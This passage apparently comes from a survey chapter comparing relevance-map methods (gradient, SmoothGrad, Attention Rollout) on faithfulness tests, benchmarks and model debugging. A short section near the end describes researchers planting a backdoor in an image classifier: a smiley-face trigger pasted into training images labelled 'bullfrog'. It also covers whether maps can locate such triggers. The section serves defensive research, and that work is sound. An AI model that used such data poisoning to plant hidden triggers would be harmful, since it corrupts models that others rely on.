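2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images, and compare this with removing random pixels.

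A good map should destroy more information than random removal, so lower accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 kinds of map on three photograph collections, with five training runs for each setting. As a second control, they ranked pixels with an edge filter that uses no model. The accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels included:

| Ranking | Birdsnap (birds) | Food-101 (dishes) |
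|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Vanilla gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The vanilla gradient did worse than random, and plain SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient despite taking 15 times as many passes. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the retrained network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients, did far better than random. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 11.09% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% with VarGrad.

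The signs of the slopes probably explain part of the poor results. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so the pixels with the steepest negative slopes came last. Removing the top 90% leaves only those pixels, which may lie on the object just as much as the steep positive ones do. SmoothGrad might then do worse than a single gradient because it is less noisy and leaves more of the object in place. When the researchers squared the single gradient before ranking, which puts the pixels in the same order as absolute values, it did slightly better than random. The table is therefore not a reliable test of the usual SmoothGrad heatmap, which displays absolute values.

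The design has two more limits. If accuracy doesn't drop, the removed pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may contain the same information. Also, the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy does drop, the original network very likely used the removed information too.

### Why retraining favours blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, question that reply with a small example. Suppose the label always equals the first of two features, and one model relies on the first feature while another wrongly relies on the second. A faithful map ranks the feature each model relies on first. For the second model, removing that feature leaves the first, which still determines the label, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that always ranks the first feature on top gets a perfect score for both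 models, though it contains no information about either. ROAR therefore rewards maps for finding features that are informative about the label, even when the model doesn't use them.

In photographs, the shape of the removed area also matters. Song and colleagues compared two random baselines on bird photographs, neither of which uses a model. One removes scattered pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. With half of each picture gone, accuracy after retraining was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% gone, it was 62% and 5%. A network can probably infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, which it can't do when a whole part such as the head is missing.

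This favours maps whose bright pixels lie close together. To test the effect, Song and colleagues blurred existing maps slightly before ranking the pixels. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Replacing each value with the highest one in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood improved the score in 74. The same two changes improved scores on ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's other distortions, in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons. Many of the gains were small, but across the unblurred maps, a measure of roughness (the total difference between neighbouring pixels) accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

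The finding casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the picture, but they did not establish why. Removing a whole object lowers accuracy whether the map has found what the network uses or merely has large connected bright areas, and the published numbers are consistent with both explanations. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's roughness next to its ROAR score.

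A stricter baseline would be a random map with the same texture, such as the map of a different photograph. If the real map scores no better than this baseline, its score comes from its texture.

### Shifting the input

The input-shift test reverses the logic of randomisation, because here the map should stay the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network that cancels the shift in its first layer. If *m* is the shift and *w* and *b*₁ are a unit's weights and bias, the new bias is *b*₂ = *b*₁ − *w*·*m*, so that

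*w*·(*x* + *m*) + *b*₂ = *w*·*x* + *b*₁

Everything after this step is identical, and the two networks give the same output for every digit.

The gradient passes because the weights haven't changed, but gradient × input fails. With one pixel and the score *S* = 3*x*, an input of 0.2 gives 0.6 for both the score and gradient × input. After the shift, the input is −0.8 and the score is 3*x* + 3, which is still 0.6, but gradient × input is now −2.4. Integrated Gradients passed this shift with a black baseline, because the baseline moved along with the image, and failed with a baseline of zero. It failed with both baselines when the shift was a chequered pattern, which then appeared in the map.

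SmoothGrad gets the same test result as the method it averages. Adding noise ε to the shifted image gives *x* + *m* + ε, which the second network processes exactly as the first processes *x* + ε. If both networks give the same underlying map for each noisy copy, they also give the same average. SmoothGrad therefore passes with plain gradients and fails with gradient × input. Attention Rollout should also pass, at least in a ViT whose first linear step can absorb the shift, because the attention matrices then stay the same.

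A method that depends on the model can still fail this test. Gradient × input fails because it measures contribution relative to zero, and the shift changes which colour zero represents. Passing is only weak evidence that a map reflects the model, since guided backpropagation also passes.

### How the choice of metric changes the ranking

Three studies from 2026 show how much a removal score depends on details that papers often treat as minor. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The last one, attention masking, stops all other tokens from attending to the patch, so the model receives nothing from it. The areas under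 the deletion curve, where lower is better, were:

| Removal method | Random order | Gradient-weighted rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

First place changes from row to row, but the top two are so close that this could be chance. The gap between the maps and a random order changes more. With black patches, the maps are barely distinguishable from random, and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, is slightly worse than random. The patches were far darker than anything in the scans, so they probably disrupted the model wherever they appeared. With attention masking, the same maps are clearly better than random.

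Poolpol and colleagues also tested plain Attention Rollout with attention masking. It scored 0.413 (lower is better), which beat random but was well behind the gradient-weighted version's 0.336. They then made the gradient-weighted maps class-independent by averaging them over all three classes, using absolute gradients. The score rose to 0.409, almost the same as plain rollout's. Most of the gradient-weighted version's advantage therefore came from being class-specific, and a fair comparison must account for this. The classifier was right only 57% of the time and the test set had 116 scans, so the exact scores may not carry over to other models.

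Some tests for language models remove words at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan found that this favors methods that give high scores overall, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the vanilla gradient kept 21. Random scores also did better at preserving the model's prediction, with 0.132 against 0.087 for the gradient.

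Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 25% of the words on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 and keep 40%, while the ranking of the words stays the same. With this correction, the gradient preserved the prediction better than random scores did, averaging 0.500 against 0.427 on Llama and 0.467 against 0.365 on Mistral across five datasets and a range of shares.

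Even with the correction, results were mixed when the test removed high-scoring words instead of keeping them. The gradient still beat random on Llama (0.878 to 0.779) but was slightly behind it on Mistral (0.490 to 0.499). A map can be good at finding words that are enough for a prediction without finding all the words the prediction depends on.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models and four tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. This win rate would be 50% by chance.

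Deletion and replacement gave the most different results for Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, while the gradient's was about 83% with both, so the better method depends on how the researcher removes words. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention's win rate was about 77% either way, which is much stronger evidence.

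In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method, the explanation did worse than random tokens under deletion. Most of these were gradient maps, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. The deletion scores alone would not have revealed this without random sets for comparison. Basu and Chakraborty give an example from a related test on written reasoning. Removing the selected steps produced a score of 0.95, which looks excellent, but those steps beat random ones only 19% of the time because removing almost anything would have damaged that model's answer.

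### A checking routine

Remove-and-retrain takes too many training runs for everyday use, and its bias makes it a poor investment for checking a single map. The following checks need only the trained model and a few dozen representative inputs:

1. **Random maps.** Run a removal test on the map and on at least 50 random rankings, and report how often the map wins. For images, include maps taken from other images, which have a realistic texture but belong to the wrong picture.
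2. **A randomised model.** Randomise the weights from the top down and recompute the map. Compare signed and absolute rank correlations and the overlap of the top 10%, because any one of these can mislead. For Attention Rollout, make sure that the queries and keys are among the randomised weights.
3. **Two removal methods.** For images, use attention masking if the model allows it and a fill colour that occurs in the data. For text, use deletion and replacement. If the map beats random with one and not with the other, report both results and treat the question as open.
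4. **Several seeds and noise levels.** Repeat the random parts of each check with different seeds. For SmoothGrad, also recompute the map with new noise and at several noise levels.

It is best to choose the output, the treatment of signs and the way of combining channels or heads before running any of these tests, because someone who tries enough settings will eventually find a map that passes.

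## What direct comparisons of the three methods have found

Comparing maps from different studies is risky because each study has its own model, images and scoring. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, avoided this by running 13 methods on eight image classifiers with the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that marks the exact outline of each object. The study ran Gradient Saliency and SmoothGrad on all eight models. It ran Attention Rollout only on ViT-B/16, the only one with both the CLS token and the global attention matrices that the method needs, so it compares all three methods on just one model.

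### Three maps of one vision transformer

Nishankar and colleagues explained the predicted class for every photograph and took absolute values of the maps. They then measured four things:

- Peak in box: how often the map's single highest point falls inside a box drawn around the object.
- Brightness on object: the share of the map's total brightness that lies inside the object's exact outline.
- Instability: the largest change in the map over three slightly altered copies of the photograph.
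- Concentration: a Gini index, which is 0 for a uniform map and close to 1 when a few pixels have all the brightness.

The averages for ViT-B/16 included:

| Map | Peak in box | Brightness on object | Instability | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point or uniform map | 61% | 18% | – | – |
| Vanilla gradient | 65% | 30% | 2.69 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | 85% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Attention Rollout | 64% | not measured | 0.09 | 0.13 |
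| AttnLRP | 83% | not measured | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 93% | 56% | 1.94 | 0.71 |

A random point does so well because the boxes cover 59% of the average picture. With 1,000 photographs, these percentages vary by about 1.5 points by chance, so the gradient and rollout may really be slightly better than a random point, but the advantage is too small to be useful. SmoothGrad's 85% is a clear improvement over a random point.

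The maps do worse when judged against the objects' exact outlines. Even SmoothGrad puts only 40% of its brightness inside them, and Grad-CAM, the best localiser in the table, puts 56% there. Nishankar and colleagues didn't compute this measure for rollout, but rollout's low concentration limits how high its share could be. The share of a map's brightness inside any region can exceed the region's share of the picture by at most the map's Gini index. Objects cover 18% of the average picture, so rollout could reach at most about 31%, and only if its brightest patches all lay on the object. That would put it level with the gradient and well below SmoothGrad.

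### Why the flattest map was the most stable

Rollout's instability is about an eighth of SmoothGrad's and a thirtieth of the gradient's. This is weak evidence that its maps are better, because a nearly flat map has little room to change. Suppose a small change to a photograph turns a rollout map of four patches from (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) into (0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.24), and a sharper map of the same patches from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The length of the change is 0.014 for the flat map and 0.14 for the sharp one. By this measure the flat map is ten times as stable, even though only its brightest patch has moved.

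Rollout is flat because it averages over heads and layers. A small change in the photograph may alter individual attention weights considerably but barely affect the product. A perfectly uniform map would have an instability of zero and contain no information about the photograph.

But flatness alone can't explain rollout's stability. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks weighted by the model's score, gave even flatter maps on ViT-B/16, with a concentration of only 0.02. Their instability was still 0.19, twice that of rollout.

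### Why the faithfulness scores barely separated the methods

Nishankar and colleagues also computed two faithfulness scores, because localisation does not measure faithfulness. For the first, they altered 224 randomly chosen pixels, recorded the change in the output and repeated this 20 times. The score is the correlation between these changes and the total relevance of the altered pixels in the map.

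The averages on ViT-B/16 were −0.027 for the gradient, −0.004 for SmoothGrad and −0.023 for rollout. Across all methods and models, the averages ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085. A statistical test found no significant difference in performance among the eleven methods that ran on every model, a group that excludes rollout (*p* = 0.57).

The design of the score probably explains much of this, so the result is evidence that the score is uninformative, not that the methods are equally faithful. The 224 altered pixels make up less than half a percent of the picture, so almost all the evidence stays in place. With only 20 repetitions, correlations between unrelated quantities would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for individual photographs scattered by 0.22 to 0.25. Taking absolute values makes the problem worse, because if altering one pixel lowers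 the model's output and altering another raises it by the same amount, an absolute map gives both the same relevance.

The second score comes from hiding pixels in the map's order, 448 at a time, and correlating their relevance with the fall in the output. On ViT-B/16, Rollout had the lowest value of all 13 methods, at −0.120, against −0.050 for the gradient and −0.034 for SmoothGrad. All three values are negative, so none of these maps was good by this measure. Across the methods that ran on every model, the differences narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.055). Nishankar and colleagues reasonably call this inconclusive, since the test has little power with only eight models.

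### SmoothGrad against the gradient on eight models

SmoothGrad's better localisation is not peculiar to ViT-B/16. Its highest point landed in the box more often than the gradient's on all eight models, and its maps were more stable on all eight. Some of the results were:

| Model | Peak in box: gradient | Peak in box: SmoothGrad | Brightness on object: gradient | Brightness on object: SmoothGrad |
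|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 82% | 97% | 44% | 46% |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 62% | 79% | 29% | 37% |
| MobileViT-v2 (convolution and attention) | 90% | 92% | 46% | 44% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 66% | 92% | 38% | 45% |

Of the eleven methods that ran in every setting, SmoothGrad had the best average rank for placing its map's peak inside the box. The study's conservative follow-up test confirmed only a few differences between methods, including SmoothGrad's lead over gradient saliency.

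The improvement in total brightness is smaller. SmoothGrad did better than the gradient on six models, tied on one and did slightly worse on MobileViT-v2. The highest point of a gradient map is often a single speck, which can fall almost anywhere. Averaging removes isolated specks, so it can move the peak onto the object without moving much of the remaining brightness there. SmoothGrad therefore helps someone who reads only the brightest spot more than someone who uses the whole map.

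This advantage does not carry over to faithfulness. On the pixel-hiding score, the gradient did better than SmoothGrad on six of the eight models. The gap was largest on MaxViT-S, where the gradient scored 0.31 and SmoothGrad −0.33. The score is too unreliable to show that the gradient is more faithful, but these results don't support the claim that SmoothGrad is. Signed SmoothGrad also did worse than a single gradient in the remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and colleagues, though that test has its own biases.

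A method's rank on one model may not hold on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by localisation on each model and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Most of the early evidence on relevance maps came from convolutional networks, so it is a weak guide to transformers.

The exact figures also depend on implementation. The researchers didn't report SmoothGrad's noise level or number of copies, and both can change a map considerably. They used a single random seed and did not break down the results by type of object. When they reimplemented Grad-CAM and tested it on 100 images, its average instability on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94. A difference that large makes it unwise to compare stability figures from different software.

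### Attention Rollout in factory inspection

Rollout did much better in one industrial test. Jia and colleagues trained a small vision transformer to sort wafer maps into nine defect patterns. Wafer maps are grids showing which chips on a silicon wafer are defective. For the deletion test, they set the highest-ranked pixels to zero, the background value in these maps. They later repeated the experiment on MVTec AD, a dataset of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, using a pretrained vision transformer to tell defective items from good ones.

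The areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better, were:

| Map of the vision transformer | Wafer maps | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random order | 0.480 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | not tested |

On wafer maps, rollout clearly beat a random order and was much better than the last layer's attention alone, so combining the layers helped. The result held in two further training runs with different seeds, where rollout scored 0.223 and 0.188. Grad-CAM, the best localiser on ViT-B/16 in the other study, was no better than random on this transformer.

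Jia and colleagues also compared the transformer's rollout maps with Grad-CAM maps of three other classifiers. Rollout ranked first of the four on wafer maps and last on product photographs. This reversal is weak evidence about the methods, because the model changes along with the method. A classifier that stays confident whatever is removed will have a large area under its curve even if its map is excellent. Without a random removal order for the photographs, nobody can tell whether rollout's 0.770 is good or bad for that model. For the vision transformer alone, RISE, rollout and last-layer attention ranked in the same order on both datasets.

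Even RISE's first place on the photographs, which it achieved with masks built from an 8 × 8 grid, is uncertain. With 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 grids, its area rose to 0.989 and 0.914, worse than rollout's, although these runs covered only 50 photographs instead of 200.

The fill mattered just as much on the wafer maps. When Jia and colleagues blurred the top-ranked pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's area rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and it fell from first to third of the four model–map pairs. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves part of it visible, so the model stays confident even if the map marked the right place. This explanation is plausible and makes zero the better fill for these grids, but such a large change shows that a single deletion score can establish little.

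The product photographs also show that localisation differs from faithfulness. Each photograph comes with a mask of the actual defect, and rollout's overlap with these masks was 0.244, about twice RISE's 0.116 on the same transformer. But removing the pixels that rollout ranked highest lowered the model's confidence less than removing those that RISE ranked highest. An inspector looking for the defect would therefore prefer the rollout map, while a developer who wants to know what the classifier relied on has more reason to prefer RISE, at least with the coarser grid.

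### Text generators

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient and rollout on several language models, using three datasets: factual statements to complete (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD v2.0) and film reviews to classify (IMDb).

They ranked the tokens with each method and made two curves. For the first, they set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much of the correct token's probability remained. For the second, they kept only the top-ranked tokens and zeroed the rest. The combined score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. Random rankings don't score exactly zero, which makes the random row the right reference point. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the combined scores were:

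| Ranking | Facts | Questions | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Vanilla gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

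The gradient was slightly better than random on the facts task and worse than random on the other two. Rollout had the opposite pattern. Last-layer attention, which requires neither gradients nor multiplication across layers, beat both on every dataset.

Averaging the last token's attention over all layers also worked far better than rollout, so the attention weights did contain useful information about which tokens mattered. Rollout lost much of it by multiplying the matrices. The causal mask is a likely cause, because it pushes rollout's weight towards the start of the text.

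This would also explain why rollout did worse on facts than on questions. In a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the final words indicate what kind of answer is needed. A ranking that favours early tokens leaves those words out when the test keeps only the top few tokens. Most of rollout's deficit on facts came from that half of the test, where it scored 15.72 against 22.78 for random. For questions, Jantsch and colleagues zeroed only tokens in the passage and left the rest of the prompt intact, so a bias against the end of the prompt could do less harm.

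Other models gave similar results. On facts, rollout was worse than random on all five models tested from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and the gradient stayed within three points of random. Four of the five were also tested on questions, where rollout beat random every time but the gradient did not beat it on any model. Results on film reviews were less consistent. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, rollout scored −27.77, below random's −1.18, while the gradient scored 8.74 and beat last-layer attention, which scored 1.13. Last-layer attention beat both the gradient and rollout in the other ten of the 11 combinations of model and dataset.

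The gradient's poor results call for caution, because it nearly matched last-layer attention in Huang and Chan's additional tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In their test of how well the highest-scoring words preserve the prediction, attention's average score was within 0.01 of the gradient's on both models, and both methods clearly beat random scores.

Jantsch and colleagues used only how the scores ranked the tokens, while Huang and Chan's random removal also took into account the spacing between scores, and this difference could matter. In Huang and Chan's test, most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. How the researchers reduced each token's gradient vector to one number may also matter, though both the norm and the dot product clearly beat random in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

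Saturation may partly explain why the gradient fails on the question task. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path, scored 61.61 on Llama-3.1, compared with 29.15 for gradient × input. But on Qwen3-4B it scored only 8.60, far below last-layer attention at 46.37, so averaging along a path does not reliably fix the problem.

Neither study included SmoothGrad. Its success on photographs is weak evidence of how well it would work on text, where the noisy embeddings don't correspond to real words. Anyone planning to use it on a language model should first compare it with the single gradient and with random rankings.

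Jantsch and colleagues developed the method in the table's last row, which sends the target token's direction back through the frozen network, using one forward and one backward pass. It had the best combined score on all three datasets with Llama-3.1, though averaged attention beat it on film reviews with Llama-2. These results come from a single run, and a zeroed embedding is an unnatural input, as the researchers acknowledge. The largest differences in score are still large enough to help in choosing a method.

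### Choosing a method

The main differences between the three methods are:

| | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How fast does the output change with each input value here? | How fast does it change on average over noisy copies? | How much of each token do the attention layers mix into the chosen vector? |
| Access needed | Gradients at the input | Gradients at the input | Attention weights of every layer |
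| Passes | One forward, one backward | Often 50 forward and 50 backward | One forward |
| Class-specific | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finest resolution | One pixel or embedding value | One pixel or embedding value | One patch or token |
| Architectures | Any differentiable network | Any differentiable network | Transformers with full attention matrices over the same tokens in every layer |
| Main failure | Speckle, and blank maps where the score has saturated | Depends on the noise level, and saturation largely remains | Ignores what attention carries, flattens with depth and favours early tokens in text generators |

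The vanilla gradient is the right choice for questions about small changes, such as which pixels would move the score if altered slightly. No other method in the table gives those slopes exactly. It also provides a first look at any network with little compute, though a dark area in the map doesn't prove that the model ignored that area.

SmoothGrad is usually the better of the two gradient methods for finding the part of a photograph that affects a particular class. Grad-CAM is also worth trying, because it needs only one backward pass and localised better on ViT-B/16. However, its maps are coarse, and Nishankar and colleagues found that it works poorly on models with linear attention. On EfficientViT-B2, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in the box only 55% of the time, less often than a random point, compared with 92% for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad is therefore a safer default for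 an unfamiliar architecture, and Grad-CAM for an ordinary convolutional network or ViT.

Nishankar and colleagues recommend rollout only when stability matters more than spatial precision. Even that is generous, because stability alone doesn't make a map informative, and a blank map would be more stable. Rollout is better suited to its original purpose, describing how attention could have carried information through a model. Jia and colleagues show that it can also pick out pixels a small classifier depends on, so it is worth testing on a ViT with a CLS token, with a random order as a baseline. Gradient-weighted attention or AttnLRP is better for explaining why the model chose one class over another, because plain rollout gives the same map for both classes.

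For text generators, the results of Jantsch and colleagues are a good reason not to rank words by standard rollout. Last-layer attention, or attention averaged over layers, takes just as little compute and did better in almost every setting. Like rollout, though, it gives the same scores whichever next token is being explained. A user who needs to know which words favoured one answer over another can use AttnLRP, Layer-wise Target Propagation, or a signed gradient of the difference between the two answers' logits. The first two take about as much compute as a gradient and account for more of what happens inside the layers.

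Integrated Gradients suits questions about how much each part of the input contributed to the output when there is a natural baseline, such as a black background in an X-ray, and time to compute the extra gradients.

Sometimes it is better to remove parts of the input and measure the effect directly than to compute a map. To find which of five documents in a prompt led to an answer, one can remove each in turn, which takes five forward passes. Doing the same for the 196 patches of a ViT takes 196 passes, which is practical for a single photograph. Removing one part at a time misses evidence that appears in two places, because either copy may be enough for the model, so it helps to remove likely duplicates together. RISE covers many combinations, but Jia and colleagues used 4,000 forward passes per image, so it suits an occasional audit better than a display that has to update while someone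 waits.

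## Using maps to find faults in a model

People often make a relevance map because they suspect a fault in a model. The model may rely on a false cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, or someone may have planted a backdoor in it. Researchers have mostly tested this use by building a fault into a model and checking whether the map shows it, or whether a person reading the map finds it.

### False cues the user already suspects

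In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network still gave the matching label 97% of the time when shown backgrounds with no animal, so it had learned the background. The maps also highlighted the background. Their structural similarity (SSIM) to a mask of the background was 0.62 for the vanilla gradient and 0.63 for SmoothGrad, while random maps score almost zero.

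That result lacks a control, because a map might highlight a striking background even if the network did not use it. The group added a control two years later in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They planted three cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each cue appeared only in images of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

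They then compared each model's maps of tagged images with a mask of the tag. The average SSIM scores were:

| Map | Model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Faulty | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Vanilla gradient | Sound | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | Faulty | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | Sound | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The faulty models' maps matched the tag well, but the sound models' maps matched it almost as well, even though those models barely responded to the tag. For dog breeds, the sound model's gradient map matched it better than the faulty model's did. A tag that is bright in the map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. Part of the reason may be that tags have sharp edges, which gradient maps can show even in an untrained network.

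The maps did much worse with the blurred background. For faulty models, the gradient scored between 0.13 and 0.29, and SmoothGrad between 0.18 and 0.30. A map can highlight a tag, but blur is a property of a large area, and a reader couldn't tell from brightness spread over that area that its sharpness mattered.

### False cues nobody suspects

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only images without it. To imitate this, the 2022 study compared the faulty model's maps of ordinary images with the sound model's. With the tag as the cue, the SSIM was between 0.32 and 0.42 for both gradient and SmoothGrad maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault.

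The similarity scores don't quite establish that. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. But a user normally has only one model, and maps from two sound models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more hopefully, that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues.

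In the study's more informative experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had heard beforehand that the model might rely on a false cue. With no explanation, the faulty model's median rating was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3 in both, but the difference was statistically significant only in the group without the warning.

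A median of 3 is a shift towards doubt, though not a rejection, so "ineffective" is a little harsh. Only TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a concept the user names, brought the median down to 2, and only for people who had the warning.

In the 2020 study, 54 people judged similar classifiers. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. However, opinions of the faulty model varied widely, and some participants still recommended it. Everyone saw both the maps and the model's predictions, so the study can't show how much the maps helped beyond the predictions alone.

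The study also tested models trained on data with wrong labels. Participants firmly rejected these models, but they overwhelmingly cited the predictions as their reason, not the maps. The maps could have helped little, because the map for a given training image looked much the same whether the network had learned from the right label or the wrong one, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 across methods.

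### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is an association that someone deliberately trains into a model so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted several in ImageNet classifiers. For one, they pasted a smiley face into a small share of the training images and labelled those images "bullfrog". Adding the face to a photograph then made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

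One study gave 16 attribution tools an easy version of the search for a trigger, using 100 images that already contained one. The trigger was a 64-by-64-pixel patch in a 224-by-224-pixel image, or about 8% of the area. The study scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask of the patch, and ran a simple edge detector for comparison.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both networks tested. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and measures the change in the output. The vanilla gradient beat the edge detector on average, but by a modest margin. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad or Attention Rollout.

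The score can understate how well a gradient map locates the patch. If a signed map has strong positive and negative values in equal measure inside the patch and zeros everywhere else, its correlation with the mask is about zero, although its absolute values would mark the patch perfectly. Scattered speckle inside the patch also lowers the correlation, even when a person would notice the cluster. The experiment is therefore better evidence against trusting individual pixels than against looking for a bright region.

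Getting an image that contains the trigger is harder. A backdoor stays inactive on ordinary photographs, and a map can't highlight a smiley face that isn't in the image. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that synthesise images to make the model give a chosen answer. These methods could sometimes reconstruct a trigger without any example of it, though they too left much room for improvement.

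### Predicting what the model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output on new inputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. They first studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, its maps. They then predicted the model's output on new images without maps.

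One model separated huskies from wolves by the background. Another classified leaves, a hard task for non-experts. The third was an ImageNet classifier that had got half of the chosen images wrong. Each group had about 30 people after the researchers removed uncooperative participants. Averaged over three rounds, the share of correct predictions was:

| What participants studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
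|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map of eye-catching areas, made without the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Vanilla gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

SmoothGrad improved predictions by about 12 points on huskies and wolves and 10 on leaves, which is the best evidence that gradient maps can teach people something about a model. The control map didn't improve them, so the benefit came from information about the model rather than just having something to look at. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method they tested, though Grad-CAM beat it on huskies and wolves by more than it lost by on the other two tasks.

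None of the maps helped explain the ImageNet errors. A map shows where the evidence is in the image, but not how the model used it. With huskies and wolves, the location is enough to show whether the classifier relies on the snow or the animal, because the two are in different places. But when a classifier mistakes one animal for another, a bright patch on the animal's head is consistent with both the right label and the wrong one.

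In an earlier experiment, maps also failed to help people understand a classifier's errors. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 crowd workers images with the correct labels and asked them to pick the wrong label the classifier had given. Maps lowered the workers' accuracy by roughly 10%.

### Working alongside the model

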